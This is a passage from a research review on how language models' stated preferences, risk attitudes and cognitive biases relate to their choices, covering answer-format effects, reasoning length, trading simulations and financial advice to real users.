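Stated preferences can predict behaviour very well when the two tasks are similar. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which they preferred in every possible pair of 72 entities. In separate conversations, they gave the models other tasks involving the same entities. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that stated preferences and behaviour put the entities in the same order.

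| Behaviour | Correlation with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities should receive a donation | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Division of a hypothetical 100,000-dollar donation | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Willingness to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on questions that earn money for an entity | Positive in two models, negative in one, no clear link in two |
| Success at complex tasks | No clear link |

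Because the conversations were separate, the model could not see its earlier answers, which rules out the problem in the study by Bai and colleagues. But asking which of two entities a model prefers is fairly similar to asking which one deserves a donation. The prediction weakened as the tasks became less alike.

Two other studies also found that preferences may not carry over from one task to another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking of outcomes for each model and topic predicted 94.4 percent of further choices between pairs of outcomes, but these consistent preferences did not reliably motivate the models elsewhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from models' answers to a set of questions, then used them to predict decisions in the last round of several games.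 Using only the last round ruled out planning for later rounds as an explanation for errors. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would obtain for itself.

### Risk attitudes in questions and bets

None of those three studies concerns attitudes to risk, which matter more for investment advice. Models often refuse to answer direct questions about their preferences, which is partly why Zheng used an investment game. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, also infer risk attitudes from choices. In one task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which it switches from the gamble is its certainty equivalent. A model that switches near 10 is risk neutral, and one that accepts much less is risk averse.

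Even these choices do not reliably predict a model's other choices. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk neutral in the token task, regardless of the wording. But when the bets were in dollars and the gamble's average value reached 10 million dollars, it would give up about 8 percent of that value for certainty. It was also strongly risk averse in a scenario where a teachers' pension fund had to choose between a sure return of 5.5 percent a year and an even chance of 12 or 2 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern.

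Claude Opus 5 identified the riskier pension fund as having the higher average return, but favoured the safe one because a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. Such caution is not necessarily a bias. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models look risk neutral in simple bets because they calculate the average payoff, not because they have a stable attitude to risk. If so, a model's description of itself as risk neutral might hold for simple bets but not for pensions.

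These results cannot show how well a model's stated risk attitude predicts its choices, because that requires both measures from the same model. Even then, a single rating, such as "moderately cautious", and a single certainty equivalent would not be enough to calculate a correlation within that model. Slama and colleagues could calculate a correlation because they had dozens of entities to compare.

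Researchers could get around this by asking about differences between situations. In the token task, Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when it played for itself and 7.76 when it played for a person. Claude Opus 5 also accepted less for a person (7.98) than for itself (9.10), while GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 9.50 in both cases. A researcher could ask each model, in a new conversation, whether it takes fewer risks for other people than for itself, and whether its risk-taking differs between small and large stakes or between bets and pensions. If Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer about playing for others, at least one would be describing itself wrongly.

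## Experiments that change the answer format

A direct question and a choice differ in both content and the form of the reply. The form alone can create a bias, hide it or change its size. If the implicit and explicit conditions of a study require different kinds of reply, researchers can mistake the effect of the format for an effect of the cue.

### No biased choices, but a six-point shift in probability

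Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, is a "System One" model, which gives software quick decisions instead of written text. It receives a question with a fixed list of options, calculates a probability for each, and returns the most probable one. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) ran several classic bias experiments on Jev. Their sunk cost test used a well-known task from 1985 and an edited version of it, each with and without money already spent on the project.

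Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses. But in the original task, the average probability it gave to investing was 1.00 percent without earlier spending and 7.12 percent with it (when "No" came first in the list). The two ways of measuring the effect therefore disagree:

effect on choices = 0% − 0% = 0 points

effect on probabilities = 7.12% − 1.00% = 6.12 points

With two options, a change in probability alters Jev's choice only if the probability crosses 50 percent, so a rise from 1 to 7 percent does not change it. An ordinary language model that drew its answers at random from the same probabilities would invest in about 7 of 100 runs instead of 1, so counting its choices would reveal the effect. At temperature 0, its choices would no longer show the effect.

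Earlier spending multiplied the odds of investing by about 7.6. The same effect on an evenly balanced decision would raise the probability of investing from 50 to 88 percent. This is an extrapolation, since Imperatrice and colleagues did not test a balanced case, but it illustrates how a clear-cut scenario can hide considerable sensitivity to earlier spending.

| Task | Change in choices | Change in probability |
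|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, original | 0 | +6.1 points |
| Sunk cost, edited | 0 | +9.2 points |
| Framing, original | +3.0 points | +34.3 points |
| Framing, edited | 0 | −10.7 points |

The sunk cost rows give the change in favour of investing when "No" came first, and the framing rows give the change in favour of the risky option under loss wording. The choices in the two framing tasks look similar, but loss wording made the risky option much more probable in one task and less probable in the other. Each version had only one scenario, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

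The measure that matters depends on how a company uses the model. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a system that acts automatically when Jev gives its choice a probability of at least 80 percent and otherwise refers the case to a person. A fall from 83 to 77 percent would therefore send a customer's case to a person, even though Jev's choice stays the same.

### Option order

Choices can also exaggerate a change in probability. In another task, Jev compared two programmes that cost the same, one that eliminated a risk and one that reduced harm more overall. It chose the larger reduction 99.6 percent of the time when that option came second and 65.6 percent when it came first. The average probability for that option fell much less, from 66.8 to 53.0 percent. Because the probabilities were closer to 50 percent, a 14-point shift in probability produced a 34-point shift in choices.

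Order effects seem to be most common when a model is undecided. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) examined 82 model-dataset pairs in which swapping the options changed at least one answer. In 79 of them, the model was less confident on average in the answers that changed than in those that did not.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found a similar pattern in investment choices. They asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by expected return and risk. After the researchers corrected for position, every model favoured the portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Position influenced the choice mainly when the portfolios were nearly identical. When they were identical, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always picked the same position.

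A study that lists "sell" first in its implicit prompts and second in its explicit ones could therefore find a gap that has nothing to do with the cue. Using both orders in every condition prevents this, but averaging the choices can still hide a preference. Suppose a model's log-odds favour the safe fund by 1 and whichever fund comes first by 2:

log-odds of the first fund when it is the safe one = 2 + 1 = 3

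log-odds of the first fund when it is the risky one = 2 − 1 = 1

A model that always gives its most probable answer picks the first fund both times, so it appears to have no preference between the funds. A cue that raised its preference for the safe fund from 1 to 1.8 would not change either choice. Buchanan and Foster instead take half the difference between the two log-odds, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which recovers the preference if the advantage of coming first is the same in both orders.

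### Rating gains and losses separately or together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how gains and losses would feel. In their stock-trading task, a share had risen or fallen by 0.2 to 12 percent, and the model had an even chance of owning it. The model rated how it would feel to learn that it owned the share, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). These ratings are stated predictions, not evidence that models have feelings.

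Some prompts contained one outcome and no history, others added the model's earlier ratings, and others listed all the outcomes for the model to rate together. Marks and Vollberg ran each version 30 times with GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, then fitted the formula

strength of feeling = β × (percentage change)^ρ

separately for gains and losses. β is the rating for a 1 percent change. If ρ is 1, the rating grows in proportion to the change, and a lower ρ means that each further percentage point adds less.

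| Model | Outcomes rated | β, gains | β, losses | ρ, gains | ρ, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | One at a time | 18.0 | 10.9 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | With earlier ratings | 9.8 | 9.6 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All together | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano | One at a time | 17.4 | 10.2 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 nano | With earlier ratings | 12.1 | 10.2 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
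| GPT-5 nano | All together | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the models rated outcomes one at a time, their ratings predicted stronger feelings about gains than about equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. This asymmetry was no longer statistically significant when their earlier ratings were visible, and it almost disappeared when they rated all the outcomes together.

The third version also made the model reply with one long list, which may have led it to spread its ratings evenly. The second version kept the one-at-a-time replies, so the list format cannot explain the change there. Longer prompts might have contributed, although Marks and Vollberg see no obvious reason why length alone would have this effect.

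The models also chose whether to buy a share before news that was equally likely to raise or lower its price. In most conditions they picked the option with the higher expected value almost every time, which left too little variation to estimate loss aversion. The exception was Kimi K2.5 when shown its earlier ratings. Its loss-aversion coefficient λ was 1.007 (95 percent confidence interval 1.002 to 1.029), so it weighted losses about 0.7 percent more than gains. In a separate task with sums of money, λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models.

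The models' stated feelings seem to contradict their behaviour when isolated ratings are compared with choices, which always set one outcome against another. This contradiction mostly disappeared when the ratings also allowed comparison.

The same issue affects Bini and colleagues' test of the 1979 gambles, which put both scenarios in one prompt. If models treat gains and losses more alike when both appear together, that test may understate the framing effect in separate conversations. Ratings of feelings are only indirect evidence for this, and running the same gambles both together and separately would settle it.

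### Forced choices and permission to abstain

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested three small models with multiple-choice questions, agreement ratings and open questions. The format changed the measured bias enough to reverse some rankings. In one passage, a boy fears failing maths while a girl finds it too easy. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from a list but answered "The boy" to the open question. When asked to rate the statement that the boy is bad at maths, it strongly disagreed.

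Researchers disagree about whether to force a choice. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that forced choices reveal preferences that models have learned to hide behind neutral answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) required models to answer only "A" or "B", an approach that *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges. A model appeared to rank countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but its scores were more uniform on a five-point scale that included one.

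A neutral answer may mask a preference in some models and reflect real indifference in others, and a single forced answer is not enough to tell which. A preference is more likely to be real if the model still shows it when the option order and wording change.

Letting models abstain also affects how well their answers to direct questions predict their choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favoured in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both tasks forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. The rankings excluded neutral answers, so few answers remained to base them on.

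Adding an option to abstain can make models abstain more often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that abstention rose 34.5 percent when an "Unknown" option was added. But in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), no model chose "none of the above" when one of the other options was correct. When none was correct, GPT-5.2 chose it 61 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3 percent. The problems in the 2026 paper had definite answers, which investment questions often lack.

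In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), changing the position of the "unknown" option switched 7.8 percent of items between an answer and an abstention.

An extra option can also change the balance between the original ones. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds of choosing one of those two over the other shifted in every model. The average shift for Gemma 4 31B amounted to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 15. Adding "hold" to a choice between "buy" and "sell" could likewise change the balance between them, as well as drawing the undecided answers.

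These results limit what we can conclude from two earlier studies. Almost all the changes in FrameBench-HPS involved the answer "uncertain", so a forced choice could have produced a much smaller or much larger framing effect. Park and colleagues did not allow "hold", so a very slight lean could have determined many of their models' decisions.

### Replies with reasons or a confidence rating

Many studies ask for replies in JSON, a format with labelled fields that software can read. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether JSON suppresses bias because it leaves no room for emotional reasoning. Eight models approved or denied requests with or without an emotional story. The approval rate was 0.5 percentage points lower with the story when models replied in JSON, and 0.8 points lower when they explained their decisions in ordinary text. JSON therefore did not seem to hide a large bias,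 but both confidence intervals run from about −4 to +3 points. The near-zero effect in ordinary text also left little bias for JSON to suppress.

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), models decided whether to act on a user's preferences, ask a question or relax a requirement. Adding a field for supporting evidence to the JSON reply raised the reported accuracy measures by 3 to 7 percentage points.

How a model is asked to give reasons can also change how strongly a cue affects its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had models judge competing answers, one of them worded more confidently. The confident wording shifted verdicts by at most 2 percentage points under one procedure for producing the explanation and verdict, and by 8 to 14 points under another. If only the explicit prompts in a bias study asked for reasons, a difference like this could be mistaken for an implicit-explicit gap.

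A confidence rating is not always a useful second measure. Jev's confidence for a choice between n options is

confidence = (n × highest probability − 1) / (n − 1).

In the original sunk cost task, earlier spending lowered the rating from 98 to about 86 percent, but this is the same 6-point shift in probability expressed on another scale. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that such a rating gives no information beyond the highest probability.

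The confidence a model states in words can mislead in a different way, by staying high when accuracy falls. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes a small, specially trained model that was 95.8 percent accurate under a natural prompt and stated about 90 percent confidence. When a rigid reply format suppressed its reasoning, its accuracy fell to 57.2 percent, but its stated confidence fell only to 84 percent. The model's unusual training may have contributed to this mismatch.

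### Longer reasoning before the answer

If biases come from hasty answers, more reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 management scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Seven models answered each scenario with and without the biasing detail. Kraishan requested reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens the models used.

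The limits often failed to control how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest positive limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 at every positive limit, and DeepSeek R1 used more than 1,000 even when the limit was zero. If a study reports only the requested limits, readers could mistake three nearly identical conditions for three levels of reasoning.

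Bias did not reliably decrease with more reasoning in any model. The reasoning models had a bias score 0.031 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than similar models that answered without reasoning (95 percent confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). Typical scores were around 0.25, so these data are consistent with at most a very small average reduction in bias.

Of the six biases, only anchoring reliably moved answers in the same direction as in humans, by 16 percent of the scale. Framing moved them by 34 percent in the opposite direction. Asking models to repeat the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 1.5 percent of the scale, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

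Kaplan's finding that reasoning can hide a tendency does not contradict this, because Kaplan deliberately trained that tendency into a small model. Despite Kraishan's results, reasoning length could still contribute to a gap between implicit and explicit cues. Naming a test may prompt a model to reason for longer, so researchers should record the number of tokens used in both conditions.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

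Leaving out replies without a usable answer can create an apparent difference in bias between prompts. Suppose a model answers "buy" in 50 of 100 runs with gain wording and 30 of 100 with loss wording, whether or not the prompt names the test. When the prompt doesn't name the test, the model also refuses to answer in 40 of the loss-worded runs. Dropping those refusals leaves 30 "buy" answers out of 60, or 50 percent, so the framing effect appears to be zero. When the prompt names the test, the model never refuses, and the effect is 20 percentage points. Naming the test therefore seems to create a framing effect, although it doesn't change the number of "buy" answers with either wording.

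Researchers can also count a reply without a preference as half a choice for each option, as Yechiam and Tarabeih did in a test with two invented currencies. This keeps every run in the data but treats a refusal as perfect indifference. In the example, it produces an effect of zero without the name, because 30 purchases plus half of the 40 refusals make 50. Reporting the refusals separately avoids assuming indifference.

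Replies missing from an analysis often cluster in particular tasks. In Kraishan's study, Qwen3-Instruct gave a quantity instead of an option number in 7.2 percent of its replies, mostly in anchoring scenarios. Kraishan excluded these replies, but the anchor may have influenced them more or less than it influenced the rest.

Software can also misread a reply without anyone noticing. Marks and Vollberg's program took the last number in each reply as the rating, but Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it. This produced 25 wrong ratings out of 2,400, some with the wrong sign. Fourteen of them fell within the allowed range, so a check for impossible values could not have caught them. Marks and Vollberg found and corrected the errors by rereading the stored replies.

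### A design that crosses cue and answer format

To separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the format, a researcher needs to test every cue in every format. One such experiment could use 40 invented investment decisions, adjusted so that the model buys about half the time before any cue is added. Each decision would be worded once as a gain and once as a loss. The prompt would begin with either a sentence that names the test ("This is an experiment on framing effects") or an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

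The model would answer in one of three formats:

- "buy" or "don't buy"
- "buy", "don't buy" or "uncertain"
- an amount to invest, from 0 to 10,000 dollars

Showing the options in two orders in the first two formats gives 800 prompts. The researcher would run each prompt in a new conversation, keep the reasoning setting fixed, and record the tokens used. They would keep refusals and unreadable replies in the data as separate categories. Option probabilities would also be worth saving where the model provides them.

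These invented results show how a mismatched comparison can mislead:

| Answer format | Framing effect, irrelevant sentence | Framing effect, test named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy" or "don't buy" | 20 points | 17 points | 3 points |
| "Uncertain" also allowed | 8 points | 5 points | 3 points |

A study that used forced choices in its implicit condition and allowed "uncertain" in its explicit condition would report a gap of 15 points (20 − 5). Only 3 of those points would come from naming the test, and the other 12 would come from the change in answer format.

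Comparing the two sentences within a row isolates the effect of the cue, because the decisions and answer format are the same for both. The gap for dollar amounts needs to be calculated separately, in dollars.

If the gap were 15 points with forced choices and zero with "uncertain" allowed, the average of the two would describe neither format. Before concluding that the cue has an effect only when the model must choose, the researcher should check for a ceiling effect by comparing the gaps in log-odds.

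## Trading simulations and advice given to real users

In ordinary use, cues come from a rising share price, the investments a client already owns, or the words a user chooses to describe a worry, rather than from someone testing the model. Tests built on such material are closer to practice, but they make it harder to tell what the model is reacting to.

### A market in which every trader is a model

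In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) gave each language model agent 100 units of cash and four shares of a single company, then let the agents trade for 20 rounds. Cash earned 5 percent interest per round. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, averaging 0.7, and at the end the agents received 14 units for every share they still held. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout, and the prompt stated this value.

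The 14 models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some markets contained 20 copies of one model, and others 12 copies each of two models. In every round, each agent received recent prices and its own latest trades, updated its notes, forecast prices up to ten rounds ahead and submitted orders.

On average, prices rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, but the models differed widely. In Llama 3.1 70B markets, prices were typically about 11 units away from 14. In DeepSeek V3 markets, they stayed almost exactly at 14, so the agents had hardly any gains or losses to react to.

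### Selling after a gain

To test for the disposition effect, Ouyang and Sui estimated a regression of this form:

sell = β × gain + γ × average forecast + agent effect + round effect + market effect

"Sell" is 1 if an agent offered to sell more shares than to buy, and 0 otherwise. "Gain" is 1 if the last price was above the average price the agent had paid. β is the increase in the probability of net selling when the agent's shares show a gain. The last three terms remove stable differences between agents, rounds and markets.

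| What the regression controls for | β, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Agent | 5.0 |
| Agent, round and market | 3.9 |
| Agent and price forecasts | 1.6 |
| Agent, round, market and price forecasts | 3.3 |

Agents sold winners more readily even after the regression controlled for their own forecasts. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the purchase price influences the agents separately from their forecasts.

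At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The agents never paid for their first four shares, so Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of those shares at 14, which is also their true value. For an agent that has bought nothing since, a "gain" just means the share is overpriced. If the agent expects the price to stay at 18, the share earns 0.7/18 = 3.9 percent per round, less than cash, so the agent should sell. If it expects the price to stay at 12, the share earns 5.8 percent and is worth keeping. A rational agent would therefore sell its "winners" and hold its "losers", and controlling for forecasts would not remove the pattern.

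After three practice rounds, a prompt also asked the agents whether they had bought above the true value or sold below it, and told them to write rules for themselves. An agent that wrote "sell above 14" in response to these instructions would appear to have a disposition effect.

A cleaner test would compare agents in the same round of the same market, who all face the same price and differ only in what they paid. The separate round and market effects don't isolate this comparison, because prices in a given market still change from round to round. The standard errors may also be too small, because Ouyang and Sui cluster them by agent even though all agents in a market react to the same prices.

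### Why separate questions gave a result near zero

Yee and Koh found almost no disposition effect when models with a rational profile answered separate, invented questions. The profile can't explain why this conflicts with Ouyang and Sui's result, because they also told their agents to be rational and maximise profit.

The two results may not conflict. Yee and Koh planned their sample of 100 simulated investors per profile and model to detect effects as large as those in people. Even if 100 investors had decided about a winner and another 100 about a loser, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points if investors were equally likely to sell or hold. Pooling four models would reduce it to 3.5 points. An effect of 3 or 4 points could easily look like zero in such a test, whereas Ouyang and Sui had more than 60,000 observations.

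The measures differ too. Yee and Koh calculate a disposition ratio from portfolio choices. In a market with only one stock, an agent has either a gain or a loss at any given time, so unlike the investors in Odean's brokerage records, it never has to choose between selling a winner and selling a loser.

Repeated trading could also create an effect that a single question cannot, because the agents carried their notes from round to round. An agent that wrote "take profits early" after a good trade might follow that rule for the rest of the game. But the purchase price was probably less prominent in the market than in a single question about selling a winner, which has to state what the investor paid. Ouyang and Sui's prompt template lists the latest trades but not the average purchase price, so an agent would have to work it out. This makes it more likely that the agents were reacting to the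 price level.

An experiment could settle much of this by telling half the agents that they had paid 10 for their shares and the other half that they had paid 18, with the current price at 14 for everyone. Any difference in selling between the two groups would come from the purchase price. Running the test both as a single question and in the middle of a market would show whether repeated trading affects the result.

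Ouyang and Sui gave the agents in some markets explicit instructions. They describe the results as changes in the agents' reasoning, but the numbers appear to be average market prices. Telling all agents to chase trends raised the average from 16.96 to 22.28, and telling them to rely less on trends lowered it to 15.44. Instructions to adopt or avoid the disposition effect made no statistically significant difference. These instructions may still have changed how readily the agents sold winners, because a market's average price depends on many other things.

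### Prompts from survey respondents and from researchers

Real users rarely describe their finances as neatly as researchers do in experiments. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts: one describing their situation, one asking for advice on spending, and one asking for advice on investing. They kept 952 responses. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only a third mentioned a dollar amount.

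The researchers then simulated the adult lives of 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. For each person and year, they drew a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied in ordinary text, and a smaller model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.

Much of the advice was sensible. A third of respondents owned no shares, while nearly everyone in the simulation ended up holding diversified stock funds. But it relied heavily on simple rules. Multiples of 10 percent made up 31 percent of the recommended saving rates, and more than 98 percent of the recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of wealth, a popular rule of thumb.

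For comparison, the researchers wrote a structured prompt that listed the person's age, job, income and account balances, along with assumptions about taxes and returns. In it, they told the model to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in portfolio theory and life-cycle planning. With this prompt, saving rates clustered less at round numbers, withdrawals were less concentrated below 4 percent, and spending fell less after a job loss.

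Better wording does not account for all of these improvements. In another test, Choukhmane and colleagues kept the respondents' own prompts but added all the financial facts and asked for figures directly. These changes alone reduced the share of saving rates at multiples of 10 percent from 31 to 18.7 percent. The structured prompt also included the sentence "I do not care about wealth after death," which is a good reason to spend faster in retirement, so part of the change in withdrawals may be a correct response to a new goal.

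### Portfolios that drift with the market

The structured prompt did not fix portfolio inertia. Suppose a client has 60,000 dollars in stock funds and 40,000 in bonds, and the stock funds rise by 20 percent to 72,000 dollars, or 64 percent of the total. A client who still wants 60 percent in stocks should move 4,800 dollars into bonds. GPT-5.2 generally left such shifts uncorrected. For each percentage point that market returns alone would have shifted the proportions, the simulated portfolios shifted by almost a full point, compared with about half a point in an earlier study of real households.

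Missing information is an unlikely cause, because the structured prompt gave the balance of every account and asked, "Should I transfer money between each of my four accounts?" The result resembles status quo bias, since the existing portfolio seems to act as the default, although nobody worded the prompt to favour it. Letting a portfolio drift can be reasonable if trading is expensive or a client's tolerance for risk rises with wealth, but the standard used here assumes neither.

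Advice based on the respondents' prompts showed the same inertia with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Men's and women's wording

Women's prompts led to more cautious advice. When the simulation used only prompts written by women, the average share of wealth in stocks was 2.9 percentage points lower than with men's prompts, and wealth at age 60 was about $60,000 (4.1 percent) lower. Blumberg (2026) reports in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* that women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", while men more often used "portfolio", "strategy" and "crypto".

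To separate the effect of a prompt's wording from that of its writer's gender, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" each time they used one of the 83 percent of prompts that did not reveal gender. The table shows how this changed a single year's advice.

| | Diversified stock funds | Individual shares, crypto and similar assets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a woman, label unchanged | −0.96 points | −0.19 points |
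| "I am a woman", wording unchanged | −0.54 points | +0.01 points |
| Both | −1.50 points | −0.19 points |

About two-thirds of the difference in stock funds came from what people wrote, and the remaining third appeared when only the label differed. Labels stating that the user was Black, Asian or white had no clear effect, unlike the stated race of applicants in the mortgage experiment described earlier.

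The part due to wording is not necessarily a bias, because someone who mentions loans and grocery bills may need a larger cash reserve. This part may also include some reaction to gender, since a model could infer from a prompt's style that a woman wrote it, even if it begins with "I am a man". The effect of the gender label is harder to justify, although the model may be treating gender as a rough guide to risk tolerance or life expectancy.

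No single user could notice this difference. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share of stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than four times the combined effect of wording and label.

### A stated risk tolerance and the rest of the client's file

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked which facts about a client determine a model's advice. They invented 1,000 clients and had four GPT models divide each client's money among 20 products. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the advice from the client's details and calculated how much each detail contributed to the predictions. If sⱼ is the share contributed by detail j, the concentration of the advice is

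FC = Σ sⱼ²

FC is 1 if a single detail determines everything, and 0.1 if ten details matter equally.

| Model | Contribution of stated risk tolerance to stock allocation | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

GPT-4o's stock advice had an FC of 0.78, almost all of it due to risk tolerance (0.882² = 0.78). The newer models took more details into account. Requiring a web search made all four models' portfolios more diversified, but also made the GPT-5.4 models' recommendations more similar across clients.

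A stated risk tolerance is an explicit cue that almost names the answer, like the word "bullish" in an analyst's report. For example, "aggressive" suggests stocks. The client's ability to absorb a loss is implicit, and a model has to infer it from age, savings, debts and when the client will need the money. Ross and Lo argue that suitable advice must consider both the willingness and the capacity to take risks, and that the models concentrate on willingness.

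High concentration can be reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, the main influence in every language model was whether the client was saving for education, which is sensible when one of the products is a college savings plan. Income may also deserve little weight in choosing the percentage of stocks, since in many standard finance models that percentage does not depend on wealth. Giving little weight to a client's need for the money within five years is harder to defend.

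Many real users do not mention their risk preferences, the detail that mattered most here. By a keyword count, only 40 percent of the investment requests collected by Choukhmane and colleagues did so. Results from complete client profiles may therefore be a poor guide to the advice given in response to the other 60 percent.

### Replies to investors on Reddit

*Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) compared replies from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, with people's replies to the same Reddit posts. In these posts, published on the forum r/wallstreetbets from 2013 to 2022, investors made a case about a particular share. Of the posts, 15,206 had human replies.

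Each reply was scored by showing a language model the post with and without the reply and asking whether the share was more likely to go up or down. The score is the probability the model assigned to "up".

| Reply | Change in the probability of "up" |
|---|---|
| People | −0.23 |
| Mistral, plain prompt | +0.03 |
| Difference | 0.26 |

Adding "You are a professional investor" to the prompt reduced the difference by about 14 percent. When a different version of Mistral did the scoring, the difference without the sentence was smaller, about 0.11, and adding the sentence reduced it by about 27 percent. Both reductions were modest, as was the effect of Bini and colleagues' rational-investor sentence.

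Mistral's replies were more bullish than people's even when the post was pessimistic, so agreement with the user alone cannot explain the tilt. Further training as a chat assistant seems to contribute, because the version of Mistral without it was only 0.02 more bullish than people under the alternative scoring.

Still, nearly nine-tenths of the 0.26 difference comes from people making the conversation more pessimistic, not from Mistral making it more optimistic. Forum users may be unusually sceptical, or they may have good reasons to doubt the posts. Calling the model's replies biased would require knowing how often such shares rose. Balasubramaniam and colleagues compare the scores with later returns, but this tests whether higher scores go with higher returns, not whether the scores are too high on average.

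### What natural cues leave mixed together

Prompts from real people include worries, omissions and habits of phrasing that a researcher might never think to test. Their main disadvantage is that the wording of a prompt and the circumstances of its writer vary together. Someone who writes about a portfolio strategy may be wealthier and know more about investing than someone who writes about grocery bills, and may have different goals. Choukhmane and colleagues replaced ages, incomes and savings with simulated figures, but other details, such as a respondent's rent, stayed in the prompt.

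Prompts from people who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions led to $46,000 less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who answered all five correctly. According to Blumberg, people who missed a question gave less information about their finances. The lower wealth could therefore reflect the missing information, the goals they mentioned or the way they wrote.

Ross and Lo avoided this problem by varying the clients' details almost independently, so that the correlation between age and savings, for instance, was only 0.025. This makes the sample less realistic, because it can include a 25-year-old with an income of $15,000 and savings of several million. The random gender labels are a useful compromise, since they change one sentence and leave a real person's wording intact.

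Real trading systems occasionally happen to allow a clean test of how a prompt affects decisions. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied agents that users had set up themselves, some of which traded real money. In one system, the prompt listed the three assets with the largest recent gains. Agents bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two were in similar market conditions. The cut-off was a display choice unrelated to the assets' quality, so the list probably caused the difference.

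Another pattern in the same records is harder to interpret. The developers had tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to state how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed their position. Agents did so before 45 percent of trades, and 5.8 percent of those positions ended in a forced closure, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. The calculation may have encouraged risk-taking, or agents may have been more likely to make it when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Adding the requirement to a random half of the prompts would have separated the two explanations.
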